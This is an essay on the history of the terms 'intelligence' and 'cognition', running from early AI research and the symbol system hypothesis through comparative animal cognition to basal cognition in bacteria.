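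This formula let researchers begin work without a theory of intelligence. But a machine may perform a feat without having any of the other abilities that accompany it in people, as the adding machine had already shown. The formula also leaves out things that nobody calls an adult intelligent for doing, such as recognising a chair or crossing a room without bumping into things.

The AI researchers Schank and Riesbeck recall that chess and theorem proving attracted the most interest in the early years, largely because they were especially hard and so seemed to show intelligence. Shannon had instead suggested, in his part of the Dartmouth proposal, starting with machines in simple, harmless environments and working up by easy stages to theorems, music and chess, an order closer to the one in which evolution produced minds.

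The mailing list defined the goal by behaviour, but the researchers' plans concerned the machine's internal processes. Marvin Minsky wanted a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions in the model before acting. He predicted that its first real attempts would then look rather clever, and that observers would have to regard its behaviour as "imaginative". The model is an internal representation, and the intelligence that observers attributed to the machine would come from cognition they could not see.

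### Cognition as information processing

The Dartmouth mailing list also included George Miller, a Harvard psychologist. Hergenhahn (2000), in *Introduction to the History of Psychology*, quotes Bernard Baars, who judged Miller the most effective single leader in the emergence of cognitive psychology. In the 1950s and 1960s many psychologists went back to explaining behaviour by what happens inside the head, a change that later writers call the cognitive revolution. This time they took their vocabulary from communications engineering and computing. According to Hergenhahn, they wanted to find out what happens to information between someone receiving it and acting on it.

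Ulric Neisser's textbook *Cognitive Psychology* (1967) popularized the new field's name and gave the best-known definition of cognition, as all the processes by which sensory input is "transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered, and used". For example, someone who reads a telephone number off a poster turns patterns of light into digits and ignores the typeface. They may notice that the last four digits are the year of a famous battle, which helps them remember the number until they dial it.

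This is cognition in the broad sense, and Neisser accepted that cognition so defined enters into everything a person does.

The definition doesn't mention consciousness or a brain, so a computer could qualify. Computer programs also offered a way around Watson's complaint about introspection. Two psychologists who disagreed about how people solve a problem could each write their theory as a program, run it, and compare its steps with what people did.

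Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had begun doing this by 1956. They came to Dartmouth for only a few days, but McCarthy remembers them as "the stars of the show". Their program, the Logic Theorist, could prove elementary theorems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Newell and Simon compared its output with records of students working with the same rules. The students only had to follow the rules to turn one string of symbols into another, so they did not need to understand logic. The program could therefore serve both as artificial intelligence and as a theory of human cognition.

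"Information" was a difficult word to base a theory of the mind on. In Shannon's mathematical theory, the amount of information in a message depends on how many other messages the sender might have chosen, not on what the message means. Some people regretted the name "information theory" for this reason and tried to change it to "the theory of selective information". A psychologist also has to account for what a thought is about, such as food.

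### Symbol systems

Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, explained how a pattern inside a machine could be about something. They gave the paper as their Turing Award lecture, and it appeared in print in March 1976. One of the questions Turing invented for his game can illustrate their explanation. The interrogator describes a chess position in which the interrogator has only a king and the player has a king and a rook. After fifteen seconds, the player replies with a rook move that gives checkmate.

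For Newell and Simon, a symbol is a physical pattern, such as an arrangement of electric charges in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into larger structures called expressions. In a chess program, an expression might consist of the symbol for a rook next to the symbol for its square. The system also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. One of these might replace the symbol for the rook's square with the symbol for another square.

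An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The rook expression designates the rook because the program's choice of move depends on where the rook stands. Other expressions designate processes, such as moving the rook to the far end of the board. The system *interprets* such an expression when it carries out the process.

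Newell and Simon added conditions that make the system general. A symbol can designate any expression. The system has expressions for every process it can perform, and it can create any expression and change it in any way. Expressions last until something changes or deletes them, and there is practically no limit to how many the system can hold. A general-purpose computer comes close to meeting these conditions, while a thermostat does not.

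Such a system solves a problem by generating possible solutions and testing them. In Turing's chess position the player has nineteen legal moves, so a program can try each one and check whether it gives mate. In a full game the possibilities multiply too fast for a program to try them all, so it needs rules of thumb, or heuristics, to try the promising moves early. Newell and Simon thought that intelligence, for any system with limited resources, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

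Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence would turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. Their standard of generality was the scope of human action. A system meets this standard if it can act in any real situation in a way that suits its ends and adapts to its environment's demands, within some limits of speed and complexity.

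Newell and Simon stressed that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false. AI researchers would test whether symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence by building programs to do tasks that seem to require it. Cognitive psychologists would test whether symbol systems are necessary by finding out whether symbol processing explains what people do.

By 1975 AI researchers had written scores of programs, each with some ability in its own domain, but general intelligence was still an extrapolation from them. The psychologists' evidence came from one species, humans, who were often solving puzzles. A good symbol-processing model of a student doing logic gives little reason to think that an octopus must work the same way.

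The hypothesis also loses most of its content if any signal counts as a symbol. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in Wikipedia's article *Physical symbol system*, remark that only a dualist or a mystic could then doubt that symbols are sufficient. Neural networks, which have dominated AI in recent years, compute with large arrays of numbers, so whether they confirm or refute Newell and Simon's hypothesis depends on whether those numbers are symbols.

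### The same thing from outside and inside

When Newell and Simon explained how psychologists would test the hypothesis, they began with man, "the intelligent system best known to us", and asked whether symbol processing could explain "his cognitive activity". They switched from "intelligent" to "cognitive" in the middle of a sentence, and their hypothesis justified the switch. If symbol processing produces intelligent action, and if cognition is symbol processing, then the two words describe the same thing, "intelligence" from outside and "cognition" from inside. A spectator calls the rook move intelligent, while a psychologist investigating how the player found it is studying cognition.

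Even if Newell and Simon's hypothesis is true, "intelligence" and "cognition" differ in meaning. Every generally intelligent system would process symbols and therefore be cognitive, but many cognitive systems would not be intelligent. A payroll program, for example, processes symbols but does nothing intelligent. Newell and Simon claimed only that such a system could be made intelligent with enough capacity and the right organisation. Researchers would also have to discover whether intelligence depends on cognition. People who use the words interchangeably assume that it does, and will find it hard to describe a machine that acts intelligently without processing symbols.

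Rapaport comes close to merging the two subjects. He describes AI, in what may be its original sense, as the branch of computer science that studies how far cognition is computable. A process is computable if a Turing machine, the idealised rule-following computer that Turing described in 1936, could carry it out. Rapaport's examples of cognitive processes include language, reasoning, planning, perceiving and acting, and he suggests that "computational cognition" might have been a better name for AI. On this view, AI can fail completely only if some essential part of cognition is not computable, and Rapaport knows of no generally accepted argument that any part is. He grants that "cognition" is vague, but sees an advantage in having to make it precise enough to program.

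Rapaport's name for the field suits only part of what AI researchers do. Jordan and Russell, in *Computational Intelligence*, distinguish AI as engineering, which aims to create intelligent machines, from AI as a science, which models human intelligence on computers. A chess program that wins by methods no person could use succeeds as engineering, but its engineer may have learned very little about human cognition.

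### Labels and simplified problems

In April 1976, a month after Newell and Simon's lecture appeared in print, the AI researcher McDermott (1976) attacked his field's habit of naming parts of programs after mental abilities. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, he called such names "wishful mnemonics". A name doesn't change what a piece of code does, but if programmers call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, both they and their readers are likely to believe that it understands something. McDermott advised programmers to call the loop something like G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding.

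One of McDermott's examples was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s. He thought its grand name had caused a lot of needless excitement about a rather stupid program for solving puzzles. McDermott was objecting to researchers who used labels in place of evidence, much as Morgan had objected to observers who credited a dog with reason because its behaviour looked reasonable. His objection leaves open whether some programs have goals or understand anything.

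According to Barton and Barrett, Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, later pointed out that researchers had given their programs tasks that people do, such as algebra and geometry, and had removed most of the detail before the program started. Deciding which details matter takes intelligence, and the researchers had already done that for the programs.

A programmer can describe Köhler's hanging banana problem in a few expressions: the banana is out of reach, the box is movable, and an ape standing on the box can reach higher. The program then has only a short search to do. This description leaves out part of the problem Köhler's chimpanzees faced, which was to pick out the box from everything else in view and see that they could climb on it.

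Newell and Simon knew about this gap. They wrote that how a system creates its own representation of a problem was still "very much on the frontier" of research. Brooks thought researchers should start instead with machines that sense and move in the real world. Turing had recommended trying that approach alongside chess, but AI researchers had long neglected it. One robot at Brooks's laboratory, named Herbert after Herbert Simon, wandered around the offices looking for empty drink cans and took them to the rubbish. This required finding its way through cluttered rooms that kept changing, though nobody would call a person intelligent for doing it. Barton and Barrett think the same human-centred tasks later shaped research on animals.

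### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block published the best-known argument against defining intelligence by behaviour. Copeland notes that Shannon and McCarthy had already outlined it in 1956, at the front of the book that had disappointed McCarthy.

If the interrogator in Turing's game has five minutes, there is a limit to how much anyone can type, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers with unlimited patience could list everything the interrogator might have typed up to each point and write a sensible reply to each possibility. The machine would only have to find the right entry and print the reply. It would do as well as a person, but Block thought it would be about as intelligent as a toaster, because the programmers would have done all the thinking behind its answers.

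If Block is right, whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. A definition of intelligence must then include the processes that produce behaviour, and the obvious candidates are the ones psychologists call cognition. Newell and Simon had linked intelligence to cognition through a hypothesis about what causes intelligent behaviour, whereas Block's argument gives a reason to link them by definition.

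Turing's 1950 paper shows how to estimate the size of such a table. He imagined a stack of paper with room for 150,000 digits, which can be filled in 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways because each place can hold any of ten digits. Block's table already fixes the machine's replies, so only the interrogator's side of the conversation needs counting. If the interrogator types 500 characters in five minutes, or about ninety words, using only 26 letters and a space, there are 27⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs.

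Most of those inputs are gibberish, and the machine could perhaps give all gibberish the same puzzled reply. Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, as if a writer had only two choices for each letter. That would leave about 2⁵⁰⁰ sensible inputs.

| Characters the interrogator types | Entries for sensible English | Entries for any letters and spaces |
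|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴³ |
| 500 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 5 × 10⁷¹⁵ |

Even on the lower estimate, the table would need more entries to cover the first 270 characters, a little over half the test, than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

The machine could find the right entry quickly if the programmers arranged the table as a tree, with one branch to follow for each character, but writing and storing all the entries would be impossible. Ordinary computers avoid this problem by working out their replies. Turing calculated that the computer at Manchester had about 10^50,000 possible states, but it needed only about 165,000 binary digits of storage because it was never in more than one state at a time.

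Copeland replies that the argument succeeds only if Turing was defining thinking. The table machine could play the game well without thinking, but only in an imaginary world with room for the table. A definition of thinking would have to hold in that world too, just as a bachelor is unmarried in any imaginable world, whereas a criterion only has to work in the actual world, where nobody can build the machine. Copeland finds a hint that Turing would have agreed. In the 1952 discussion, Max Newman remarked that a computer could find the best move in chess by analysing every variation, though this would take thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that the question of time would involve "all the real technical difficulty".

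Coelho Mollo also replies that the laws of nature make Block's machine impossible, which he says Block mostly recognises. Coelho Mollo doubts that we should rely much on people's intuitions about such an outlandish machine. His own behavioural account of intelligence is operational, so it need not cover such a contrived case.

These replies don't help anyone who defines intelligence as a certain kind of behaviour, because the table machine is a counterexample to that definition. But the calculation does help researchers who use behaviour as evidence of intelligence. If a machine keeps up a long and unpredictable conversation, it cannot be reading all its replies from a list. It must be working some of them out, although the conversation alone may not reveal how.

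The evidence is much weaker when the exchange is short or the questions are predictable, since a list of prepared answers might be enough. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The examiner can follow up any answer with a question the student could not have prepared for.

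## From animal intelligence to animal cognition, 1976 to 2020

Psychologists who studied people were using the word "cognition" by the late 1960s, but those who studied animals adopted it later. Yoerg and Kamil (1991), in *Integrating Cognitive Ethology with Cognitive Psychology*, recall that strict behaviourists almost completely dominated research on animal learning for thirty years before interest in animal cognition revived in the 1970s. By 1998 there was a journal called *Animal Cognition*, and "animal intelligence", the term Romanes and Thorndike had used, was going out of fashion.

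Psychologists who borrowed experiments from the study of human memory deserve more credit for bringing the word "cognition" into the study of animals than the zoologist who is usually given some of it, who wanted scientists to ask what animals experience. A dispute over whether vertebrates differ in intelligence at all then gave researchers a reason not to go back to the word "intelligence".

### Griffin's question

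The American zoologist Donald Griffin was known for discovering, with Robert Galambos, that bats steer by listening for echoes of their own calls. In 1976 he published a book on whether animals are aware of what they do, and five years later he expanded it to answer his critics.

Griffin recalls in the enlarged edition of *The Question of Animal Awareness* (Griffin, 1981) that as a student he toyed with the idea that migrating birds steer by the sun or the stars. His elders objected that the birds would need an almanac to correct for the sun's movement across the sky. In the 1950s other researchers showed that birds do make roughly this correction. Griffin made the same kind of mistake himself. For several years he did not seriously consider that bats might also hunt by echo, because experts thought a tiny insect would reflect too little sound. When he and his colleagues tested the idea,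 bats in a dark room kept catching fruit flies while loud noise drowned out the sound of the flies' wings, but gave up when a fairly weak ultrasonic noise interfered with the echoes.

Griffin blamed these mistakes on a "simplicity filter", which he suspected was also hiding animals' conscious thoughts. The comparison is limited, because he could interfere with echoes to test whether bats hunt by them, but nobody knows what to interfere with to test whether a bat is aware of hunting.

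Griffin's main argument was that neurons and synapses work in much the same way in people and other animals. If mental experience depends on what neurons do, the simplest assumption is that other species have it too. He saw that, by this reasoning, a bee's experiences would be as similar to a person's as its neurons are, and that some readers would find this embarrassing. He suggested that one could avoid this conclusion by saying that human minds differ in how the neurons are organised. But that weakens the argument for every other species, since their brains are also organised differently from ours.

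Griffin was more convincing about anthropomorphism, the mistake of crediting animals with human traits. Critics who dismissed the idea of animal thoughts as anthropomorphic were assuming that only humans have thoughts, which was the point in dispute. Griffin hoped to get evidence from animal communication, such as the dances honeybees use to tell each other where food is. He called the new field cognitive ethology, after ethology, the study of how an animal's behaviour is adapted to its natural life.

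Yoerg and Kamil object that Griffin's theory made no predictions. Their example is the plover, which flutters along the ground as if it had a broken wing when an intruder comes near its nest. Carolyn Ristau, who worked with Griffin, found that plovers adjusted this display to what the intruder did, and displayed more intensely to someone who had threatened the nest before. Yoerg and Kamil take the more intense display as a sign that a plover remembers individual intruders. But they could not think of anything a plover would do only if it *intended* to lure the intruder away.

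### A word from human psychology

In the same year as Griffin's first edition, psychologists met at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia to discuss cognition in animals. The resulting book, *Cognitive Processes in Animal Behavior* (Hulse, Fowler and Honig, 1978), opened with an essay on what cognitive terms mean and went on to Pavlovian conditioning. Griffin noticed that several chapters reported data suggesting awareness but did not directly address consciousness.

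They had little need to, because by then they could use the information-processing language of human psychology to ask what happens between a stimulus and a response. Yoerg and Kamil give the example of a memory test that Saul Sternberg devised for people in 1966 and that Sands and Wright later gave to rhesus monkeys. A monkey saw a series of one to six colour slides, then one more slide, and moved a lever to indicate whether that last slide had been in the series.

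Each extra slide in the series added about 13 milliseconds to the time the monkeys took to correctly recognize a test slide from it. They took longer to reject a slide that had not been in the series, and that time also grew with the length of the series. They remembered the first and last slides in the series better than the ones in the middle. People show the same patterns.

Yoerg and Kamil conclude that monkeys compare the new slide with each remembered slide in turn. The timing fits this explanation, though searching all the slides at once might also take longer as their number grew. Either way, researchers can learn something from the 13 milliseconds without deciding how clever the monkey is or whether it is conscious of searching.

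Much of human cognition is unconscious too. In one experiment, people heard an ambiguous sentence such as "Three men sat on the board" in one ear while a word such as "executives" or "workers" played in the other. They could not remember the word, but it affected how they understood the sentence. Yoerg and Kamil therefore thought Griffin was wrong to confine cognitive ethology to conscious thought.

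Griffin still had considerable influence. In *Donald R. Griffin's Question of Animal Awareness*, Ristau describes his effects on biology, psychology, philosophy and animal welfare. But most psychologists who adopted the word "cognition" used it to mean information processing and left his question about awareness open.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1985 the British psychologist Euan Macphail concluded that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence. He called this his null hypothesis, an assumption that scientists should keep until the evidence overturns it. In *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, Colombo and Scarf (2020) revisited his claim after 35 years of further experiments.

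Macphail called a difference between species qualitative if one has a mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently. He found no case in which researchers had shown a kind of learning in one vertebrate species, looked for it systematically in another, and failed to find it.

In many experiments one species did better than another, but Macphail thought the differences might be explained by contextual variables, features of an experiment that affect an animal's performance but are unrelated to its intelligence. Bitterman, whose ranking of vertebrates by their learning had collapsed by 1975, had named the main ones: the demands a task makes on the senses and on movement, how hungry the animal is, and how attractive it finds the reward. Macphail added that there is no complete list of such variables, so nobody can be sure of having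 ruled them all out.

Matching experiments show how much these variables can matter. An animal sees a sample, say a circle, and then has to choose the circle rather than a vertical line. An animal that succeeds may have learned the rule "choose the one that matches", or it may only have memorised what to do with each arrangement of the pictures, so researchers test it on pictures it has never seen. Infant chimpanzees needed 816 trials to reach about 85% correct with their training pictures, and then did just as well in their first 24 trials with new ones.

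Pigeons usually failed this test in early studies. One apparent success came from birds trained on red and green and then tested on yellow and blue. But pigeons tend to treat yellow as like red and blue as like green, so the test colours were hardly new to them.

In 1997 Anthony Wright varied how many times a pigeon had to peck the sample before the choices appeared. Birds that pecked it once or not at all failed with new pictures, while birds that pecked it 20 times did about as well as they had in training. Wright proposed that pigeons prefer to treat the whole display as one pattern, and that pecking the sample makes them attend to it separately.

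Colombo and colleagues then found that 20 pecks were not enough if the birds had trained on only two pictures. Two pictures allow four arrangements (two samples, one wrong choice for each, and two sides for the right answer), which a pigeon can memorise. Three pictures allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, which are harder to memorise, and with those the pigeons learned to match. With these settings, the pigeons' results looked much like those of monkeys in an earlier study:

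| | Monkeys | Pigeons |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the sample before the choices appear | 1 | 20 |
| Pictures used in training | 2 | 3 |
| Transfer to a new colour and a new shape | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer to two new shapes | No | No |

Before 1997, a comparison of monkeys and pigeons would have given good reason to think that only monkeys could grasp sameness. This strongly supports Macphail's caution about qualitative differences. Honeybees have since learned to match too, and have transferred the rule from one sense to another. Colombo and Scarf say nobody has shown such a transfer in a non-human primate.

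Their other main comparison is less conclusive. Monkeys and pigeons can both learn to press a list of pictures in a fixed order. When researchers then show two pictures at a time, monkeys do well on every pair, but pigeons only guess at pairs from the middle of the list. Monkeys, unlike pigeons, also respond more slowly the further down the list a pair begins, as if they were running through the list from the top. Scarf and Colombo suspected that the sudden switch to pairs had confused the birds. They added a few trials with the middle pair to ordinary sessions with a four-picture list, and all four pigeons did well, so the birds knew which picture came first. But that result is about accuracy, so it leaves open whether pigeons search the list as monkeys seem to.

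### Why a claim about intelligence needs a scale

Macphail set out his case again in a 1987 journal article, and the published replies were mostly hostile. One pair of commentators called his hypothesis an epitaph for comparative cognition. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow made the most damaging objection, that there was no agreed definition of intelligence that would give a quantitative scale. Without one, he argued, nobody could justifiably say whether quantitative differences exist.

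The pigeons in the table, for example, needed 20 pecks and three pictures, while monkeys needed one response and two pictures. No experiment provides the scale needed to judge whether this makes pigeons less intelligent, or by how much.

In 1980 Thomas had proposed a scale with eight levels of learning. The lowest was learning to ignore a stimulus that has no consequences, and the highest was using a rule of the form "A if and only if B". By 1986 pigeons had reached the sixth level by picking out photographs that showed a tree or a person. Thomas and a colleague had spent about two years trying to show that rats could learn to pick the odd one out, also a sixth-level task, but the rats had performed only at chance. Researchers had tested the seventh level almost entirely on monkeys and apes, and apparently nobody had tested the eighth on any animal. Even with complete results, the scale would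 measure intelligence only for people who agreed that intelligence consists of logical rules.

Barlow's objection applies less well to the qualitative half of Macphail's claim. Researchers don't need a scale of intelligence to ask whether a pigeon has a concept of sameness. But while a success shows that a species has the ability, no number of failures can show that it lacks it, because someone can always propose another contextual variable to explain them.

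Colombo and Scarf accept Barlow's criticism and recommend comparing "specific, definable, and measurable capacities" instead of intelligence. They take the idea from D'Amato and Salmon, who suggested in 1984 that researchers look for a small number of "kernel" abilities they could measure in many species. Yet by the end of their review, Colombo and Scarf are comparing intelligence again. They agree with Macphail that non-human vertebrates do not differ qualitatively, but think they differ quantitatively. They argue that the main difference in "intelligence" is how much an experimenter has to adjust the contextual variables before an animal succeeds, because this reflects how flexible the animal's behaviour is.

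Under this suggestion, researchers would measure what Macphail wanted to exclude. An animal that can use what it knows only in very particular conditions does seem less flexible. But humans, who are also primates, designed the experiments, and a monkey may need fewer adjustments partly because pictures and levers suit a primate's eyes and hands.

Macphail's papers came too late to introduce the word "cognition", and their titles all contain "intelligence". The dispute was a turning point because it showed that researchers could go on discovering what pigeons and monkeys can learn, but had no agreed way to tell from the results which was more intelligent.

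### What Shettleworth's definition let in

Many researchers have used the definition of cognition from Sara Shettleworth's 1998 textbook *Cognition, Evolution, and Behavior*. Colombo and Scarf quote it as the "mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act on information" about their surroundings.

A hunting bat shows what each part of the definition includes. The bat *acquires* information when it hears an echo, so perception counts as cognition, although few people would call an animal intelligent just for hearing. It *processes* the information when it works out where the insect is. In one species of bat, neurophysiologists found an orderly map of echo properties, including distance, on the surface of the brain. Such a map is cognitive under the definition even if the bat can use it without learning, whereas Morgan had reserved "intelligence" for profiting from experience.

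The bat *stores* information if it returns to a place where it fed well. The definition does not require it to know why returning is a good idea, whereas Romanes had required knowledge of means and ends. The bat *acts on* the information by turning towards the insect, whether or not the action is new, clever or successful. A driver who mistakes a paper bag for a dead animal and swerves is certainly using cognition, but is not showing much intelligence.

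The definition is also about *mechanisms*, whereas an intelligence test produces a score. It covers all *animals*, from wasps to people, without suggesting that some have more of anything than others.

Replacing "intelligence" with "cognition" therefore changed the status of Macphail's contextual variables. If a pigeon does badly because it sees yellow as similar to red, someone measuring intelligence has to correct for its eyesight, while someone studying cognition in Shettleworth's sense has learned something about pigeon cognition. Hunger and the appeal of the reward are still outside influences, but much of what Macphail wanted to subtract is now part of the subject. His null hypothesis also becomes plainly false if it is about cognition, because bats have a way of acquiring information that pigeons lack.

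This let researchers compare a bat with a pigeon without ranking one above the other, and they no longer had to use a word that most people associate with IQ scores and the ranking of human groups. It is hard to say how much that association influenced them. Yoerg and Kamil attributed the revival to the growth of human cognitive psychology.

The new definition did not settle how animals solve particular problems. In one standard experiment, an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. It then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. Chimpanzees, monkeys, rats and pigeons mostly choose B, as they would if they had ranked all five items and reasoned from the ranking.

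But a simpler model gives nearly the same result. Suppose the animal treats the new pair as B and C on a third of the trials, as C and D on another third, and as an unfamiliar pair on the rest. In the first case it chooses B, because B beat C. In the second it avoids D, because D lost to C, and so chooses B again. In the third it guesses. It will choose B on 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 of the trials, or about 83%, which is close to the rate for many animals. Paper wasps have also passed this test, and Colombo and Scarf think the wasps' tiny brains should make people wary of describing success on it as logical inference.

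The choice of B is cognitive under either explanation by Shettleworth's definition. Colombo and Scarf, who adopt this definition, say they use "cognition" mainly for convenience and do not mean to imply anything beyond associative learning. Researchers who use the word in its narrow sense will read "pigeon cognition" in a paper's title as a much larger claim.

### Looking for *g* in other species

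The word "intelligence" remained in use. The bookseller NHBS describes the 1978 conference volume as a landmark in the study of "animal intelligence" and, in the next sentence, as the birth of comparative cognition. Library cataloguers filed Griffin's book under both "Animal intelligence" and "Cognition".

Some researchers also kept looking for intelligence in Spearman's sense, the general factor *g* behind the correlations among different mental tests. To look for it in animals, they give many members of a species the same set of tasks and check whether individuals that do well on one task do well on the others. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way in water, telling odours apart and learning to fear a signal. One general factor accounted for 38% of the variation in the mice's performance.

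Studies of chimpanzees have given conflicting results about a general factor. In 2010 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees on tasks involving space, quantities, tools and social cues, and found no general factor. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees nearly the same tasks, found evidence of one, and estimated that about half of the variation in overall performance was inherited.

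Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed this research in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). They judged the results for rodents and primates to be consistent with general intelligence, but wanted further tests of whether the statistical factor was intelligence. Flaim and Blaisdell were more reserved in *The Comparative Analysis of Intelligence* (2020). They noted that test batteries consistently produce positive correlations in people but have produced inconsistent results in animals, and they proposed designing batteries differently so that researchers could compare species.

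Contextual variables are a problem here too. Some mice may do better on every task that involves food or an unfamiliar place because they are hungrier or less frightened than the others, and these differences may produce a general factor that has little to do with learning.

Simon Reader and colleagues looked for a factor that distinguishes species, rather than individuals, from each other. In 2011 they counted published reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation and social learning in 62 primate species, and corrected for how much research attention each species had received. A single factor explained about 65% of the variation. Their analysis comes closer to ranking species by intelligence than a battery of tests for mice does, but it covers only primates and depends on what observers thought worth reporting.

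### One cognition or many

Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, argue that a species can have some mental skills without having others. They criticise several well-known theories of why some animals became "intelligent". The proposed causes are living in complicated social groups, handling food with tools, domestication, and helping to raise each other's young. Each theory assumes that one evolutionary pressure produced a whole set of skills. Bräuer and colleagues think that people expect skills to occur together because they do in humans, and that researchers then judge other species by how many of the human skills they have.

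Their examples include following a pointing finger. Domesticated animals can use a human's pointing to find hidden food, but apes, though good at many other tasks, do not do so reliably unless they have had a lot of contact with people. Apes have little reason to expect such help, since in the wild they compete for food and rarely inform each other about things. Wild chimpanzees do seem to plan ahead, building their night nests in the direction of the tree where they will feed the next morning. Scrub jays, which are only distantly related to apes, hide food, steal from each other's stores and take precautions against theft.

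Such cases count against the idea that a species is simply clever or not. They are weaker evidence against *g*, because dogs as a species could be good at following a pointing finger and poor at using tools, while the individual dogs that do best at one also do best at the other. The findings from the 62 primate species are harder to reconcile with Bräuer and colleagues' view, because species that did well at one skill tended to do well at others. Bräuer and colleagues say that they emphasise cases that contradict the theories they criticise, so their examples cannot show how common such cases are.

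They define cognition very broadly, to cover everything from sensing to acting however simple the process, and decline to call some kinds more sophisticated than others. But they add that it matters to them that individuals behave flexibly and do not rely only on innate or learned strategies. Flexibility is one of the most common elements in definitions of intelligence.

They also praise a pioneering article, which they cite as "A synthetic approach to the study of animal cognition", for urging psychologists to study more kinds of skill and to consider each species' natural way of life. They evidently mean Kamil's 1988 article, but his and Yoerg's reference list gives its title as "A synthetic approach to the study of animal intelligence".

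## Cognition claimed for bacteria, slime moulds and plants, 2000 to 2026

Shettleworth's definition of cognition mentions animals, but a bacterium also takes in information about its surroundings, keeps it for a few seconds and acts on it. Since about 2000, a growing number of biologists and philosophers have argued on these grounds that bacteria, slime moulds and plants are cognitive. Some also call them intelligent, which is a further claim that needs more evidence.

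The search for cognition in all living things, with or without nervous systems, is now called basal cognition. The name comes from a slide that Pamela Lyon showed at the end of a workshop in Austria in 2018, but the idea is older. Washburn began *The Animal Mind* with the amoeba, and the biologist Brian Goodwin published a paper called "Cognitive biology" in 1977. Lyon and Cheng (2023), in *Basal cognition*, insist that the phrase names a method, not a special kind of cognition. Biologists find the simplest organism that does what they want to explain, work out how it does it, and test whether the same principles hold in more complicated organisms.

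### Starting from people or from life

In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer develop a contrast that Lyon introduced in 2004. An *anthropogenic* approach starts from human cognition and looks for something like it elsewhere. A *biogenic* approach starts from what any organism has to do to stay alive, and treats human cognition as one very elaborate case. The contrast is about method, so someone could take the anthropogenic approach and still conclude that bacteria remember things.

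Lyon and Keijzer grant that there are good reasons for starting from people, who are the only example of cognition that everybody accepts and who invented words such as "memory" to describe their own experience. But the starting point affects what researchers notice. Microbiologists use a violet stain, the Gram stain, to sort bacteria into two groups by their cell walls. For a long time they took this for a deep division in nature, but later work blurred it. Lyon and Keijzer think human reasoning works like such a stain, making behaviour that resembles it easy to notice and plainer behaviour, such as moving towards food, easy to miss.

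Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, compares cognition with respiration. People presumably became interested in breathing because they die without it, but biologists went on to study other organisms and found that all of them share some of the chemistry. Nobody now judges a yeast cell's respiration by how closely it resembles a person's. Lyon thinks cognition may be the only biological function that scientists still measure against a single species.

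Lyon adopted Shettleworth's definition and added a purpose. Lyon's 2020 version defines cognition as the information-processing mechanisms an organism has for "becoming familiar with, valuing, and interacting productively with" its environment, so that it can survive, grow and reproduce. Lyon, Keijzer, Detlev Arendt and Michael Levin proposed a similar working definition in *Reframing cognition* (2021). To make it usable in experiments, they divided cognition into a toolkit of capacities that researchers can study more or less separately. The toolkit includes sensing, memory, learning, decision-making, communication and valence, which is how good or bad something is for the organism at that moment.

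The added purpose makes the definition stricter for machines. A payroll program processes information, so it could count as cognitive under Neisser's definition, but it fails this one because it isn't an organism and has no needs to meet. Lyon and Cheng accept that all living things are cognitive by this standard, and point out that an article on recognising extraterrestrial life lists the use of information to survive among the signs of being alive. Since any newly found microbe is cognitive by definition, researchers can only discover which of the capacities it has and how they work.

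Lyon's 2015 review sets out how differently people can understand the name of each capacity. These are some of the entries, slightly simplified:

| Capacity | Broad, biological reading | Narrow, human reading |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeping information for any length of time | Keeping information independently of the stimulus that supplied it |
| Learning | Any change in behaviour that comes from experience | Classical conditioning, or changing the rules that govern behaviour |
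| Problem solving | Selecting a behaviour when much is uncertain | Rational decisions and abstract thought |
| Anticipation | Changing behaviour because one event usually follows another | Expecting something because of past experience, or planning |
| Communication | Any mechanism for starting a purposive interaction with another organism | Words or other symbols that have meanings and follow rules |

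The phrase "bacterial memory" in a title doesn't show which reading the writer intends. Researchers also disagree about what each reading covers. Lyon counts classical conditioning under the narrow reading, whereas Clayton lists associative learning among the non-cognitive processes.

### How a bacterium steers

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. If the concentration of food rises as it swims, it goes longer before the next tumble, but it doesn't turn towards the food.

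That is enough to get the cell to the food. If runs towards the food last 1.5 seconds on average and runs away from it last one second, a cell swimming at 0.02 millimetres per second ends up 0.01 millimetres closer after one run of each kind, or five times its own length.

To respond to a rising concentration, the cell needs some trace of the earlier concentration. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that it has one. They quickly mixed bacteria into a stronger solution of a substance that attracts them. Its concentration was then the same everywhere, but the bacteria stopped tumbling for a while, as if they were swimming towards its source. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg found that the cell's behaviour depends on the difference between the concentration over the last second and the concentration over the three seconds before that.

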